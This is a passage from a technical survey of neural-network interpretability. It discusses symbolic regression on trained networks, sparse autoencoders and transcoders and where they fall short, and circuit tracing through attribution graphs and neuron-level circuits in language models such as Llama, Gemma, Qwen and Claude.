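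Cranmer and colleagues also applied their method to a problem without a known answer, predicting how much dark matter surrounds a clump in a simulated universe. The extracted formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. They also trained the network without the densest 20% of clumps. The network's error on those clumps was 0.142, compared with 0.089 for the formula extracted from it.

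A scientist would be pleased with a formula that works better than the network it came from. But the formula and the network must differ substantially on the densest clumps, so the formula is a poor guide to what the network does there.

### The Lorenz system and other known equations

In the force experiments, the inputs were already the right quantities. Tan and colleagues also tested a case where the network first has to find them. The Lorenz system is a simple model of chaotic motion with three variables:

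ẋ = 10(y − x)

ẏ = x(28 − z) − y

ż = xy − 2.7z

where a dot means the rate of change. The researchers converted the three variables into ten measurements by taking random weighted sums, and showed the network only these. A linear layer reduced the ten numbers back to three, an MLP predicted their rates of change, and another linear layer converted the result back to ten.

Nothing in this training favours the original x, y and z over weighted sums of them, and the network found its own set. The equations extracted from the MLP were correspondingly longer. One of the three was

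x₀(−0.34x₁ − 4.46) − (x₁ + 0.53)(0.01x₂² − 16.31) + 8.72x₂

where x₀, x₁ and x₂ are the network's own coordinates. After a linear change of coordinates, the equations trace out the familiar two-lobed shape of the Lorenz system. They aren't quite the Lorenz equations in disguise, though. The original equations multiply at most two variables together, and no linear change of coordinates can alter that, but this one contains x₁x₂², a product of three. So the extraction recovered the motion approximately, in coordinates that nobody chose.

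The MLP was more accurate than the equations on the trajectory used for training and testing, with a mean squared error of 8.2 compared with 15.7, but the equations did substantially better over 200 new trajectories. As in the dark matter example, the equations were more useful than the MLP in unfamiliar conditions because they didn't reproduce everything it did.

In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained networks on just ten data points while penalising them for violating a known physical equation. From the network for heat spreading along a rod, symbolic regression extracted

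sin(3.144x) · e^(−1.981t)

This is very close to the exact solution, sin(πx) · e^(−1.974t). The task was much easier than finding an unknown law because the network had only two inputs and its training included the form of the heat equation.

If a network is too complicated for one equation, an equation might still describe its behaviour near a single input. LIME, a common method for explaining individual predictions, fits a linear formula near the input. Tan and colleagues compared it with SLIME, which uses symbolic regression to find its formulas, and report that SLIME came closer to the network on average across eight datasets. But SLIME sometimes does better than LIME and still fits poorly. In three of five tests on house prices, its formula fitted the network's nearby predictions worse than a constant equal to their average would have.

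### Equations in place of a language model's MLP blocks

Language models don't have a few named inputs or an architecture that gives each part a known role. Tan and colleagues nevertheless replaced MLP blocks in the 28-layer model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each block takes 1,536 numbers, passes them through 8,960 neurons, and returns 1,536 numbers. That is far too many variables for symbolic regression.

They first compressed the data using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted sums that account for most of the variation. This reduced each block's input to 32 numbers and its output to eight. For each of the eight outputs, they used 6,000 samples to search for an equation in the 32 inputs. They replaced the blocks in order of how much damage each replacement did on its own, starting with the least.

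They compared the equations with two controls to find out where the damage came from. One compressed the input and output but kept the full MLP in between, and the other removed the block. The unmodified model had a perplexity of 10.79, and the table shows how much each change added to that.

| Blocks changed | Equations | Compression only | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 |
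| 3 | 1.651 | 1.653 | 2.249 |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from the compression, not the equations. This holds for up to three blocks, where the equations add no further loss, and for most blocks changed one at a time. The block in layer 1 (counting from 0) is an exception. Compression alone raised perplexity by 4.8 there, while compression with equations raised it by 1,982.

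With more blocks, the equations do much better than the MLPs they are supposed to imitate. A likely reason is that compression gives each MLP distorted inputs unlike those it was trained on, whereas the equations were fitted to compressed inputs. With seven blocks, keeping the MLPs and compressing their data is even worse than removing them, so the result of compression alone is no longer a fair measure of how much compression harms the equations.

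Another reason not to count the match as a success for the equations is that they preserve only about a fifth of the first block's measured benefit. Removing the block worsens performance by 0.565, and replacing it with equations worsens it by 0.444. Even that fifth might not require equations, since PCA adds back the block's average output, and a constant equal to that average might do nearly as well. The experiment doesn't compare the equations with such a constant or with a simple linear formula.

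Replacing one block made the model only 2.4% faster and reduced its memory use by only 2.7%. In Tan and colleagues' measurements, models with up to four replaced blocks offer some of the best available combinations of speed and perplexity. They state that this holds for up to seven, but with five blocks replaced, Qwen processes 5,302 tokens a second, while the unmodified Llama-3.2-1B processes 6,048 at the same perplexity of 14.21.

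These surrogate equations take little compute, but they don't explain the model, because each variable is a weighted sum of 1,536 numbers with no known meaning. PCA selects these sums because they vary a lot, whether or not the model uses them as units. The force laws were informative because their variables were distances and masses. Some networks, such as the Kolmogorov–Arnold networks in a later section, are designed to be easier to turn into formulas, but their inputs also need known meanings for the formulas to explain anything.

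### Odd formulas for arithmetic

Tan and colleagues also fitted equations to a language model's answers, where the inputs do have a clear meaning. They asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to add and multiply three-digit numbers, convert temperatures, and count the ones in a string of six binary digits. For multiplication, the highest-scoring formula was

x₁ · (x₀ + 1 / (1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀))

The first part of the formula is the correct product, x₀x₁, and the rest adds a small error. For 484 × 726, the formula gives about 351,219 instead of 351,384.

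The correction is probably there because the model makes mistakes, but it's unlikely to describe how the model makes them. The sine repeats about every 6.28, which has no obvious connection to decimal digits. The search could use only addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines and exponentials. If the model had failed to carry a digit, for example, no short formula using these operations could express that, and the search would have had to fit the error with something else.

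For every task except counting, the correct formula was also among the candidates, but the scoring rule ranked a more complicated one higher. Tan and colleagues take this to mean that the model is mostly right, with some systematic errors. The formulas can suggest where to look for such errors, but not which neurons or attention heads cause them, because the researchers used only the model's written answers. For counting, there are only 64 possible strings, so listing the model's answer to each would be a simpler complete description than a formula.

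## Learning a sparse set of features with autoencoders and transcoders

The equations that replaced a language model's MLP blocks in the previous section were hard to interpret because nobody knew what their variables meant. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be used to look for better variables. It is a wide one-layer network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units, in the hope that people can name what each unit represents. A transcoder applies the same idea to the computation inside an MLP block. Both methods produce many units that people can name, but it is much less clear that the model uses those units.

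### The formulas

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation x, a list of numbers from one place in the model, into a longer list f:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

The decoder turns f back into an approximation of x:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Wₑ and W_d are tables of weights, and bₑ and b_d are constants. Each column of W_d is a direction in the space of activations. The decoder multiplies each direction by its entry in f and adds up the results. Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary and call each entry in f a feature. Since the model may not use these entries, "learned feature" is a safer name.

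If any number of units could be active, it would be easy to rebuild x with units that meant nothing in particular. The loss therefore includes an L1 penalty, here on the units' activity:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and λ sets how strongly the loss penalizes activity. Training usually keeps every direction at length 1. Otherwise it could halve the penalty without switching any features off, by halving all the activations and doubling the lengths of the directions.

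The L1 penalty measures sparsity less directly than a count of the active units, but gradient descent can minimize it. The count stays the same when an activation changes slightly, so its gradient is zero. However, the L1 penalty also makes activations too small. If x is exactly one of the directions and we ignore the constants, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the learned feature's activation is 0.9 instead of 1.

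Top-k SAEs avoid this shrinkage by keeping the k largest entries of f and setting the rest to zero, so the loss needs only the reconstruction error. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each unit and leave values above it unchanged. Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU SAEs reconstruct best at a given sparsity, but that better reconstruction does not reliably make an SAE more useful.

A transcoder has the same form and a different target. It receives the input of an MLP block and has to produce the block's output:

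L = ‖MLP(x) − (W_d f + b_d)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

An SAE trained on the block's output can show which directions are present there, but not how the block computed them. A transcoder unit's encoder weights show which inputs activate it, and its decoder direction shows what it adds to the residual stream, so researchers use transcoders to trace circuits, the subject of the next section.

### Training and labelling

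Two studies from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set the pattern for later work. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model.

Researchers first choose where in the model to record activations. Bricken and colleagues used the MLP neurons of a one-layer model. Templeton and colleagues used the residual stream halfway through their model, because it is smaller than the MLP layer and probably contains more abstract features. They also hoped to catch features that several layers represent jointly. The researchers then run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations. Bricken and colleagues used eight billion of them.

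The next choice is the number of learned features. Bricken and colleagues tried between 512 and 131,072, and examined a dictionary of 4,096 most closely. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better and make finer distinctions, but they take more compute to train and leave more units unused. The three dictionaries for Claude had about 1, 4 and 34 million units, of which 2%, 35% and 65% were dead, meaning that they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. One remedy is to reset the encoder weights of dead units during training so that they respond to activations the SAE reconstructs badly.

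The choice of sparsity is also a compromise, because a larger λ or a smaller k leaves fewer active units to explain on each token but increases the error. According to Barez and colleagues, values of k between 32 and 150 are common. No single number measures how good these choices are. Bricken and colleagues looked for one, but in the end they combined reconstruction error with the share of tokens that activate each unit, tests on toy models with known features, and their own reading of the results.

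To label a unit, researchers collect passages that activate it, and a person or a language model describes what the passages have in common. A language model then uses the description to predict which unseen passages will activate the unit. The passages should cover weak as well as strong activations, because descriptions tend to fit the strong ones better. Researchers can also set the unit to zero or to a high value and check whether the model's output changes as the description suggests. SAE training uses only the activations, not their later effects, so passing this test is independent evidence that the label is right.

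The best-documented unit in the one-layer model responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate this unit, and 98% of those that activate it strongly. No single neuron responds in the same way. The unit's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron most correlated with the unit responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Bricken and colleagues also trained a dictionary on a copy of the transformer with shuffled weights. They could interpret little in it apart from units for single tokens, so the features found in the trained model can't come from patterns in the text alone.

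In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found units for famous people, countries and errors in code. One unit responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the team had trained the SAE only on text.

### How a sparsity penalty can mislead

The network that stores three features in two neurons shows why a sparse description may be wrong. It represents the features by the directions w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). When features 1 and 2 both have the value 1, the neurons' activations are w₁ + w₂ = (0.5, 0.87).

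| Dictionary | Code for (0.5, 0.87) | L1 penalty (times λ) | Active units |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three true directions | w₁ and w₂, each at 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The same, plus (0.5, 0.87) | the new direction at 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both codes rebuild the activation perfectly, and the second is sparser by either measure. So the loss is lower with a composite feature, a single unit for "1 and 2 together", although the network has no such feature. This happens even when the original directions don't overlap. If two directions of length 1 are at right angles, their sum has length 1.41, so the composite adds 1.41 to the sparsity penalty instead of 2.

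The encoder gives another reason to learn composites. No single ReLU layer can read all three features correctly both alone and in every pair. The unit for feature 1 would have to output 1 whether that feature was alone, with feature 2 or with feature 3. Its encoder weights would then have to be orthogonal to both w₂ and w₃, which together span the plane, so the weights would be zero and the unit could not respond to the input. But with six directions, one for each feature and one for each pair, the encoder f = ReLU(2d · x − 1) for each direction d gets every case right, with exactly one unit active.

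A composite unit saves more when its parts occur together more often. If features 1 and 2 are independent and each is active 1% of the time, the extra unit is useful on one input in 10,000. In language, many properties occur together much more often than by chance, and a dictionary with millions of units has room for the combinations. The dictionary can become more like the local code described in the first section, with a unit for "red circle" even if the network represents "red" and "circle" separately.

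We can't tell from the activations alone which description is right, because a network with a real fourth feature in the direction (0.5, 0.87) would produce the same ones. We also have to look at how later layers use them.

In a related effect called feature splitting, a single unit in a small dictionary becomes several more specific units in a larger one. The one-layer model's 512-unit dictionary had one unit for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, while its 4,096-unit dictionary had three. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to strings that encode ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues had not known to look for that last distinction. They conjecture that a model has some ideal set of fine-grained features, often in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary summarises the clusters.

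In feature absorption, a general unit fails to activate because a more specific one has taken over part of its direction. Barez and colleagues give the example of a unit for words starting with S that does not activate on "short", while a unit for the word "short" does. This happens because the sparsity penalty is lower when one unit represents both features. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two directions at right angles. Coding the word with a unit for each direction gives a penalty of 2, but a single unit that points along their sum gives 1.41. The reconstruction is just as accurate, because "short" always starts with S. Someone who relied on the general unit to detect words starting with S would miss "short", and nothing in the unit's label would indicate the exception.

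An SAE can compute the wrong values for features even when it has all the right directions. Cui and colleagues consider three features with values 0.5, 1 and 0.8. The first has a neuron to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along a second neuron, so they partly cancel. The SAE gives their values as 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which makes the strongest feature appear weaker than the first. For a simplified SAE without constants or a penalty, they prove that it fully recovers the features when they are so rare that two are almost never active at once. Real text is unlikely to meet that condition.

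### Different seeds, different features

If SAEs found a model's own features, two SAEs trained on the same model should find the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares pairs of SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, with only their random starting weights differing. An algorithm matched each unit in one SAE with a unit in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible. Matched units counted as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 between their encoder directions and also between their decoder directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

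The two SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 units in Pythia-160M, a small language model, and 30% of their 131,072 units in Llama 3 8B. Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of units without a match. With nine SAEs trained on the smaller model, about 35% of one SAE's units still had no match in any of the others.

Some of the unmatched units were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the other SAE had no similar unit. So a clear label is not evidence that a unit belongs to the model.

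Wider dictionaries had a smaller fraction of their units in common, while longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than top-k SAEs, and earlier studies of narrower SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90% agreement. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, soften this picture somewhat. They estimated how likely each unit was to reappear in another training run. The stable units carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in text, but groups of them covered similar regions of the activation space from run to run. For example, two SAEs can find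 the same plane but use different directions within it. An unstable unit may therefore be an arbitrary direction within a real structure in the activations.

### Probes and the part left unexplained

A good dictionary should also make other work easier. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by training probes (simple readouts) for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether one sentence implied another.

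For each task, they picked the SAE units whose average activity differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, usually 16 or 128, and trained a probe on those. They compared these probes with ones trained on the raw activations. They expected SAEs to help most when data were poor, because a probe should be less likely to overfit a few meaningful units than thousands of raw activations. So they also tested the probes with as few as two training examples, very unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples, wrong labels, and test examples unlike the training ones.

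Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved results when the method for each task was chosen using validation data. This was fairer than reporting the best of many SAEs, since some would win by luck. With plentiful data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes made results slightly worse on average. With scarce or unbalanced data, adding them made no meaningful difference. For wrong labels and unfamiliar test examples, the researchers compared SAE probes directly with an ordinary probe and found no advantage.

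One task was to detect the phrase "living room", with the test examples in another language. The SAE had a unit for mentions of living rooms, but the probe also relied on others, including one for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant unit helped a little. The study removes one of the main practical arguments that the units are right, but it doesn't rule out that they are. A probe on raw activations can find a useful direction whether or not a dictionary contains it, and SAEs may help with other tasks.

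Dictionaries also leave out part of the activations. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the one-layer model, replacing the neurons' activations with the output of the 4,096-unit SAE lost 21% of the MLP's benefit to the model's predictions. With 131,072 units, 5.5% of the benefit was lost. Errors can build up when a model has many layers. Barez and colleagues cite an 18-layer model in which transcoders replaced all the MLP blocks. Each transcoder unit could write to its own layer and to later ones. The most likely next token of the model with transcoders matched the original's on only about half the prompts. Nobody knows what the missing part does, and it could include the mechanism a researcher is looking for.

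Reconstruction error disappears if the network itself computes with the dictionary's vectors instead of its original activations. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) retrained networks to replace each chosen layer's activation with the sum of a few vectors from a fixed list. On sequences generated by a machine with 100 states, single vectors identified the states with 97.1% precision, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. However, the retrained network they analysed made valid moves between states only 64% of the time, down from 97%. The drop was smaller in versions that allowed more vectors at once.

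### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Researchers adopted SAEs and transcoders because they believed single neurons were too polysemantic to study. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many of the most active transcoder units were copies of neurons.

The models in the study have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums:

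a = σ(g) · u, where g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x

When g is large, σ(g) is close to g and a is close to g · u, so a changes fastest along the input direction u · w_gate + g · w_up. If g and u have similar magnitudes, this direction points along w_up + w_gate when u is positive and along w_up − w_gate when u is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations, each with an encoder and a decoder direction like a transcoder unit.

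They call a transcoder unit a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both closely match those of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In most of the 13 published transcoders they examined, these units form a separate cluster, so the category isn't just a product of the threshold. The table shows results for a layer two thirds of the way through each of several models, using a threshold of 0.6.

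| Model | Neuron features, share of dictionary | Share of all activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.3% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.2% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.0% | 38.0% |

A small part of the dictionary thus accounts for most of the activations, because neuron features activate more than ten times as often as the others. The rise across the Gemma models may not mean that larger models have cleaner neurons, because the dictionaries are equally wide and those for larger models therefore have fewer units per neuron. The shares are also lower with the stricter threshold and an average over the whole second half of each model, ranging from 14% to 59%, with seven of the 13 transcoders above half. Neuron features are usually less common in early layers.

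Shabalin and Piotrowski then asked which units reflect what the MLP computes. They used its Jacobian, a table of derivatives that shows how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over its active units:

J = Σ d eᵀ

where e is a unit's encoder direction and d its decoder direction. They compared the two tables by cosine similarity. For one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored the same, and all the other units together scored about 0.05. Keeping only the most active neurons of the original MLP did better than the transcoder in late layers, by 0.1 to 0.2.

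This test favors neuron features, since the MLP's own Jacobian is a sum of similar terms, one for each neuron. But the definition doesn't require the remaining units to contribute so little. If they were real features spread over many neurons, they should have accounted for some of the derivative that the neuron features missed.

The seed test gave a similar result for top-k transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer from different random starts and counted the units that appeared in both.

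| Units in dictionary | Reappear with another seed | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

In the narrowest dictionary, 78% of the units that reappeared were neuron features. A dictionary with a million units had only 22,000 stable ones, close to the 20,480 that the layer's 10,240 neurons already provide. In JumpReLU transcoders with about 262,000 units, however, 67,000 units reappeared and only 13,000 of them were neuron features. The study doesn't explain what the rest are, and they are the main reason to doubt its broader claim that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the MLP.

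In a top-k transcoder, many of the other units had hardly been trained. The median similarity between a unit's random starting encoder direction and its final one was near zero for neuron features but 0.48 for the rest, and some of the rest had barely moved. A unit that barely moved may get a plausible label even though its direction comes largely from its starting weights. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most active units of both kinds had moved far from their starting directions.

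When the encoder started at the neurons' directions, with a little noise added, the share of units whose encoder had a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. Training also reached the same loss sooner and left fewer dead units. Very different dictionaries can therefore fit equally well, and we can't tell from a low loss which one the model uses.

Some features described in earlier studies also matched neurons. Of eight Gemma units that track the model's position in a line of text, seven each followed the activity of a single neuron. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Removing them cut accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%, and removing 87 related transcoder units cut it to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 units that closely matched neurons cut accuracy to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Removing both groups together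 did far more damage than these separate results suggest, so the looser matches may matter more than they appear to.

### What transcoders add

Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the few dozen most active neurons in the MLP on each token and trained a linear correction to their output. This left far more of the MLP output's variance unexplained than a transcoder does, but it kept the model's predictions closer to the original's. Some of what transcoders rebuild therefore seems to have little influence on predictions. The comparison may favour the neurons, because the researchers trained the correction partly to keep the predictions close.

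Neurons are also harder to interpret when only moderately active. In one test, a language model saw ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another, and had to say which unit a new passage activates. The model did about equally well on neurons and transcoder units when the passages were those with the strongest activations, but noticeably worse on neurons when the passages came from the whole range of activations.

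On the 113 probing tasks, by contrast, the best single neuron matched or beat the best transcoder unit in all eight models. The transcoders did better at recognising specific pairs of words. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security", and built test sets that also contained each word without the other. For each pair, they chose the most accurate neuron and the most accurate transcoder unit from the first six layers, then looked up the passage that activated each one most. In Gemma 3 4B, that passage contained the pair for 75.6% of the chosen transcoder units and none of the chosen neurons.

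A probe could still read the pairs from eight neurons at a time, with an average score above 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The neurons carry the information together, but none is devoted to it, as superposition predicts for features that are individually rare. A high probing score therefore doesn't show that a dictionary has a unit for the property.

Finding such units depends on how the transcoder was trained. For Qwen 3 4B, one training method produced matches for 21.7% of pairs and a simpler method for 2.6%, though their probing scores were similar. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the neurons themselves matched 20.1% of pairs.

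Transcoders can also separate the meanings of a polysemantic neuron. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one late layer are active, but none is specific to red. The transcoder has units that combine two to four neurons and respond to red alone. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that transcoders can resolve real polysemanticity, but they are unsure to what extent the model itself represents such features.

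Their main results cover base models with 1 to 27 billion weights, mostly on English text, and transcoders that each imitate a single layer. They looked at strong activations and measured interpretability automatically, without a systematic study by human readers. The Jacobian describes only the effect of very small changes, so units that look irrelevant in it could still matter when a researcher switches them off or turns them up.

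## Tracing circuits

Researchers trace circuits to find the units that produce one behaviour and the connections between them. Until recently, most researchers traced circuits through the learned units of SAEs or transcoders. Newer studies have found small circuits of neurons, at least for narrow tasks.

### The procedure

A common test case is subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", a language model should prefer "have" to "has". Researchers pair this sentence with one that reverses the answer, "The secretary near the cars". They also need a number that measures the behaviour. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. A natural measure is the difference between two logits:

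m = logit("have") − logit("has")

The researchers next choose the units, such as neurons, attention heads or SAE units. The same neuron at two positions in the sentence counts as two units, because it may matter at one position and not at the other. They estimate how much each unit contributes to m, keep the k units with the highest scores, and mean-ablate the rest. They then measure m again on new sentences, and repeat this for different values of k to see how large the circuit has to be.

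Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, judge a circuit C by two ratios that earlier studies had also used:

Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the average value of m in the full model, and m(∅) is its value when every unit is ablated. m(C) is its value when only the circuit's units keep their own activations, and m(M without C) is its value when only the circuit's units lose them. If these four values are 5, 1, 4.6 and 1.8, faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9, and completeness is 0.8/4, or 0.2. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name.

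A circuit can be faithful and still leave out a backup mechanism. Suppose either of two neurons can produce the right answer without the other. A circuit with just one of them is perfectly faithful, but ablating that neuron from the full network does no harm because the other takes over. The completeness score is then 1, which shows that the circuit is incomplete.

### Estimating a unit's effect

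The surest way to score a unit is to ablate it and run the model again, but that takes a separate run for each of hundreds of thousands of neurons at each token. A cheaper estimate multiplies the difference in the unit's activation between the paired sentences by a gradient:

score(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v

where v(x) is the activation on the original sentence and v(x′) the activation on its partner. If a neuron's activation is 3 for the plural subject and 1 for the singular, and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to m, the score is 0.4. A single backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all units at once.

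The estimate fails when a unit's effect levels off. Suppose m = min(v, 1), and v is 2 on the original sentence and 0 on its partner. The unit raises m by 1, but the gradient at v = 2 is zero, so the score is zero too. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. Here the gradient is 1 when v is below 1 and 0 when v is above 1, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct. However, this method takes several backward passes, and its results can be noisy in deep models.

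Arora and colleagues also used relevance patching (RelP). For scoring only, RelP replaces each nonlinear step with a multiplication that gives the same result on the current input. At v = 2, it would treat min(v, 1) as 0.5v, which has a gradient of 0.5, so a single pass gives the correct score of 1. In a transformer, RelP freezes the attention patterns, the rescaling factors and part of each neuron's gate. It also halves the gradient wherever a gated neuron multiplies two weighted sums, because the neuron's output would otherwise be counted twice, once through each sum. The researchers still test the resulting circuit in the original model.

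### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trace the connections behind a single prediction. They replace the MLP blocks with cross-layer transcoders, whose units can write to later layers as well as their own. This replacement often changes the predicted token, so for the prompt under study they add an error term to each block's output, equal to the difference between the original output and the transcoders' reconstruction of it. They also freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values in the original model. The substitute model then reproduces the original's outputs exactly on that prompt.

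Freezing makes the direct effect of one unit on another linear. The graph has an edge from unit s to unit t with strength

A = aₛ · wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the total weight of all the direct paths between them. A unit with activation 2 and a weight of 0.3 to the next unit contributes 0.6 to it. Adding up all the edges into a unit gives its input before the threshold. The graph also includes the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and the error terms. Nothing leads into an error term, so the trail stops there.

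Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues remove nodes and edges with little influence on the output, counting indirect paths as well as direct ones. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then group related units by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough.

One graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. Some units track the numbers' last digits, and others track their approximate size. One group responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. Another path estimates the sum at around 92, and the two results combined give 95.

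The calculation needs more than one step, with intermediate units for pairs of digits, because a single transcoder unit can't respond only to a total such as 5. A transcoder unit applies a threshold to a weighted sum, so its input has the form f(a) + g(b) when the model adds a and b. Suppose a unit responded to a total of 5, and therefore to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its inputs for those two pairs would be positive, and they would add up to the same amount as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. At least one of those other inputs would then have to be positive, so the unit would also respond to 4 or 6.

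To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of the units for "ends in 6" in the original model. The model then output 98 with high confidence, keeping the tens digit but giving the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the units for "ends in 9" should have produced an answer ending in 2, but the model output 91. The graph correctly separated the two paths but did not fully predict the effect of disturbing one.

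Over many such tests, the corrected substitute's response one layer after a change was similar to the original's (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. The error terms guarantee that the substitute matches the original's outputs on the unchanged prompt, so this match is weak evidence that the two share a mechanism.

Frozen attention leaves other gaps in the graph. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the attention heads attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph also didn't explain how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. Error terms can also hide parts of the computation. In a request for malware disguised with scrambled letters, almost all the nodes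 on the scrambled words were errors, so nobody could trace the model's refusal back to those words.

Anthropic has released an open-source library for making attribution graphs, and other researchers have since built similar graphs from neurons.

### Circuits made of neurons

Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with neurons and found neurons worse on every measure. But they ignored every neuron whose activation fell below a threshold, although a weakly active neuron can still matter. Arora and colleagues instead scored every neuron by its estimated effect on the output.

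They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Their sentences ranged from simple ones ("The parents are") to ones with a clause between subject and verb ("The athlete that the managers like does"). For each of four sentence types, they scored the units on 300 pairs and tested the circuits on 40 others. They compared neurons with the coordinates of the MLP output, the attention output and the residual stream, and with units from SAEs trained on each of these three.

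Earlier comparisons usually measured an MLP block at its output, after W₂ has mixed the neurons' activations. Arora and colleagues measured the activations before this step and, with integrated gradients, found circuits about 100 times smaller. This is probably because neurons form a privileged basis and output coordinates don't. A single neuron typically writes to all 4,096 output coordinates, so preserving its effect may require keeping thousands of them. Some of the evidence that neurons make poor units therefore came from measuring output coordinates instead of neurons.

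With integrated gradients, SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller than neuron circuits, but RelP removed this difference. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the method needed one backward pass where integrated gradients had used ten. The main result also held when the researchers scored units without paired sentences, and when they replaced ablated activations with zeros instead of means. In Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion weights, neuron circuits were again far smaller than circuits of output coordinates and about as small as SAE circuits.

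Many of the neurons have recognisable roles. One responds to plural nouns in several languages. At the subject, the circuit mostly uses neurons in middle layers that track whether the noun is singular or plural. Just before the verb, it uses neurons in the last layers that track the verb's form.

The two hundred neurons are only part of the mechanism, however, because the ablation applied only to MLP neurons and left all the attention heads working. The means used in the ablation also came from similar sentences, so they preserved what those sentences had in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The circuit explains how the model selects between two forms of a verb once the rest of the model has narrowed the options.

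The connections are also far less sparse than the neurons. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and kept only the strongest edges between them. They needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. That many edges are too many for a person to read through, unlike a list of 200 neurons.

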